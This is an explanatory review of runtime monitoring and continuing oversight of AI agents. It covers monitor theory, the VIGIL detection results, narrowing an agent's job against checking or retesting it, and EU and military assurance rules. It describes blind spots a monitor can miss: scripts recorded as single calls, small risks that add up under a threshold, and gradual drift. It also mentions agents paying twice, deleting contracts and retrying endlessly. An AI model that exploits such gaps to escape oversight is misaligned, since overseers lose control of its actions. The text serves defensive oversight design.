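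The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. All three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can achieve if it sees only the steps of a run and can respond only by halting it. Call the first i steps of a run a prefix. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every run that breaks the rule has a prefix that no later step could put right. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run outside it, there must be a step i such that

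σ₁…σᵢ followed by τ is outside Γ, for every continuation τ

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. The restriction exists because the monitor has no access to a run's future steps. If a run that looks bad could still turn out well, halting it might cut short an acceptable run, while letting it continue might allow a violation.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to store whether the program has read a file. Before the first read, it allows everything. Afterwards, it halts the program if it tries to send a message. The rule about supplier contracts works the same way, except that the monitor stores a list of the contracts opened so far.

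"The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is not a safety property, because the agent could still pay an invoice however long it has waited. Adding a thirty-day deadline makes it a safety property, because an invoice still unpaid on day 31 is a breach that can't be undone. But a monitor can't enforce the deadline by halting the agent on day 30, since that doesn't pay the supplier or stop time from passing. Schneider notes that a requirement must be a safety property to be enforceable, but that some safety properties still can't be enforced.

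Other rules concern how runs compare with one another. No single payment can break a rule that the company must pay its Portuguese suppliers as promptly as its German ones. Schneider gives the example of information flow, where a violation depends partly on what the program would have done in other possible runs.

"Serve the company's purpose" has several of these difficulties. If the agent pays an invoice twice, it could still ask for a refund or deduct the amount from the next bill, and the finance manager might be satisfied at the end of the month. Many runs that look bad halfway could still end in a way the company would accept, so a monitor could not report a definite failure at any step. The verdict may also depend on facts outside the record, such as whether the timber arrived.

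Some failures of the purpose cannot be undone, for example when money reaches a fraudster who withdraws it, or when the agent deletes the only copy of a contract. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) cites a theorem that any rule about single runs combines a safety property, which cannot be repaired once broken, with a liveness property, which every unfinished run could still satisfy. The company can therefore use a monitor to check for irreparable harms and judge the rest of the purpose by sampling results, though someone first has to identify those harms.

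Ligatti and colleagues also prove that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can hold back the agent's actions or insert its own. Suppose every payment needs a ledger entry, which the agent writes after paying. The rule is broken until the agent writes the entry. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either block the payment or risk the entry never being written. One that can hold back actions holds the payment until the agent has written the entry, then releases both. This works only when the agent can continue without the action's result, as it may after a payment but can't after a search.

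### How well monitors detect violations

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL, the monitor that caught the unvalidated camera estimate, on 152 recorded agent runs, of which they had labelled 72 as breaking a rule and 80 as harmless. They gave the same rules to three other systems.

| Method | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL, which checks the whole path | 69 | 8 |
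| A language model that reads the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| AgentSpec, which applies rules when an action is proposed | 34 | 12 |
| Progent, which uses lists of permitted calls | 40 | 47 |

Li and colleagues chose these runs to test rules about the order of steps and which file a step used, which favours VIGIL. The gap nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, a public security benchmark where a single action is usually enough to reveal a violation. VIGIL caught 298 violations, and the other three caught between 285 and 297. Tracking earlier steps therefore helps mainly when the rules depend on them.

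VIGIL's errors had two main causes. The first was that VIGIL records a script as a single call, without the steps inside it. It therefore missed a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check that the rule required between the two steps. The second was mistranslation by the language model that turns the English rules into formal ones, which caused false alarms. In one case, the model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

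Processing a run took 4.38 seconds on average. The check took 0.27 seconds, and the translation took most of the rest. A company could translate its rules once, have someone correct the translation and reuse it, which would reduce the delay and the errors.

If one run in a hundred broke a rule, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct at VIGIL's false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. VIGIL did better in the study of vendors' skills, where Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts, but violations were common there. Both tests measure detection in recorded or simulated work, and neither shows whether an agent finishes its job properly after a monitor stops it.

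### Narrow, check or retest

The company has three ways to keep an approval meaningful after the agent starts work. The simplest to understand is to narrow the operating envelope. The agent might pay only registered suppliers, only in euros, and send everything else to the finance manager. If the manager receives 15 per cent of 500 invoices a month and spends ten minutes on each, the work takes 12.5 hours a month. The company no longer has to worry about how the agent handles foreign currency, and its earlier tests cover more of the agent's remaining work.

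For broad jobs, this produces many false alarms. Progent flagged more than half of the harmless runs in the test above, because the rules for those jobs rarely listed every safe command, file and value. An agent that manages suppliers would often be flagged for the same reason.

Checking actions as they occur lets the company keep a wider operating envelope. But someone has to write and maintain the rules, and the engine that checks actions against them can fail. If it does, the company must either stop its agents or let them work unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping them wherever regulation requires a guarantee.

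Repeated validation covers qualities that no rule captures, such as whether the agent's emails are tactful, but it can require many runs. About 200 test runs after each change are enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. If twenty dependencies each change once a year, the company would need about 4,000 runs annually.

The company also has to know when something has changed. When a task starts, the engine in Kaptein and colleagues' design computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the agent's definition and compares it with the registered one. Editing a prompt or adding a tool changes the hash, and the agent cannot start until someone registers it again. But if the definition identifies a rented model only by name, the hash stays the same when the model's weights change under that name, so the company also needs to retest on a schedule.

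| Response | What it assures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the envelope | The agent cannot take the excluded actions, if the barrier works | People do the excluded work |
| Check each action | The agent does not break a stated rule in the steps the monitor sees | Writing rules, delays and false alarms |
| Retest after changes | The current version has an estimated failure rate on work like the tests | Repeated runs, and gaps before an unnoticed change comes to light |

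For the invoice agent, narrowing its job is probably the best option, because most invoices are ordinary and the manager can handle the rest. An agent with a broader job has to rely more on checks and retests. There is little evidence on how often to retest. Mirto and colleagues, who found few papers on whether validity lasts, point to the US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer sets out in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The furniture company could likewise decide in January which invoices the agent must process correctly after any change of model, before it is under pressure to get the agent working again.

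### Where monitoring stops helping

A monitor can only be as complete as its rules. The payment for missing timber would pass any engine whose policies don't cover delivery. Li and colleagues found similar gaps in vendors' published instructions. NVIDIA's workflow set no limit on retries, so agents kept resubmitting jobs to a GPU cluster. An example in Cloudflare's instructions broke a rule on handling secrets from the same bundle.

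Small risks can also add up even when each one stays below a monitor's threshold. If each of ten payments independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a monitor that blocks anything above 50 per cent will allow them all, although the chance of at least one mistake is about 40 per cent. A running total would help. For example, the engine could call in a person once the summed risk of the payments it had allowed reached 0.2.

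Gradual drift is harder to detect, because every action may score low while the overall pattern moves away from what the company approved. Kaptein and colleagues suggest tracking the distribution of scores across many runs, but say nobody has settled how to connect this with checks on single steps.

Both calculations assume that the scores are probabilities, but so far Kyvvu's engine uses them only as indications of severity. A score of 0.7 would be a calibrated probability if about 70 per cent of the actions that receive it were violations. Measuring that share to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 320 labelled cases at that score. Blocked actions make this harder, because the company doesn't see what would have happened. People also have to agree on what counts as a violation, which for many policies is a legal or organisational question.

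Finally, the company cannot recall an email. If the agent is another firm's service that supplies only logs, a monitor can report the message but not prevent it. Even a check before sending can use only what the company knows at that moment. The company could make some actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding all payments until five o'clock or keeping deleted files for a month. Halting a run also carries a risk. If the engine ends the run after the agent has paid an invoice but before the agent has recorded the payment, the agent may pay the invoice again on the next run.

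### From approval to continuing oversight

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting consensus lists runtime assurance among ten principles for managing agents. It requires an agent's accumulated memory and actions to keep the properties that testers validated, even as the agent's inputs and surroundings change. Developers should build restorable memory checkpoints, organisations that use agents should decide when to intervene, and cloud platforms should clear each session's state when it ends. Monitoring has to work independently of the agent's own reports. The principle is non-binding guidance and covers only the properties that someone chose to validate.

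The EU's AI Act is law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Kaptein and colleagues had in mind, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and that most of the duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, reports that the date for systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028.

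Many agents will fall outside these duties. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices becomes high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines also cover agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the work into harmless-looking steps would not exempt a system.

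For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after putting them on the market (Article 72) and to carry out a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider therefore has reason to describe in advance how an agent's memory may develop and to test the agent across that range.

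It is much less clear what happens when an agent drifts in a way that nobody planned. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the definition vague. Article 96 obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on it, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think-tank report from June 2026, describes them as still in preparation. The postponement gives providers time, but Nannini and colleagues object that providers cannot comply if they cannot trace an agent's drift, and a later deadline doesn't solve that technical problem.

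Military buyers face the question sooner. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues use the framework of an assurance case to examine what could justify such promises. An assurance case consists of a claim about the system in use, evidence gathered under test conditions, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

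The furniture company's 300 phone calls, for example, are evidence about June's payments. To make a claim about July's, the company has to argue that the agent, the suppliers' accounts and the mix of suppliers have stayed the same. If the provider replaces the model, the calls are still good evidence about June, but the company can no longer argue that the agent is the same.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind them, mostly by damaging the argument in this way. They conclude that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole command system will behave. Once the methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as that the system stays within a bounded mission or obeys a constraint that software can enforce. The decision to put the system into service becomes "a continuing act", because each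 piece of evidence needs conditions under which it expires and someone has to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The study assessed published methods but did not test a command system, and it left for later research whether a human operator can supervise one effectively. This question matters for every version of the cycle, because a person who has to approve hundreds of paused actions a day may stop reading them.
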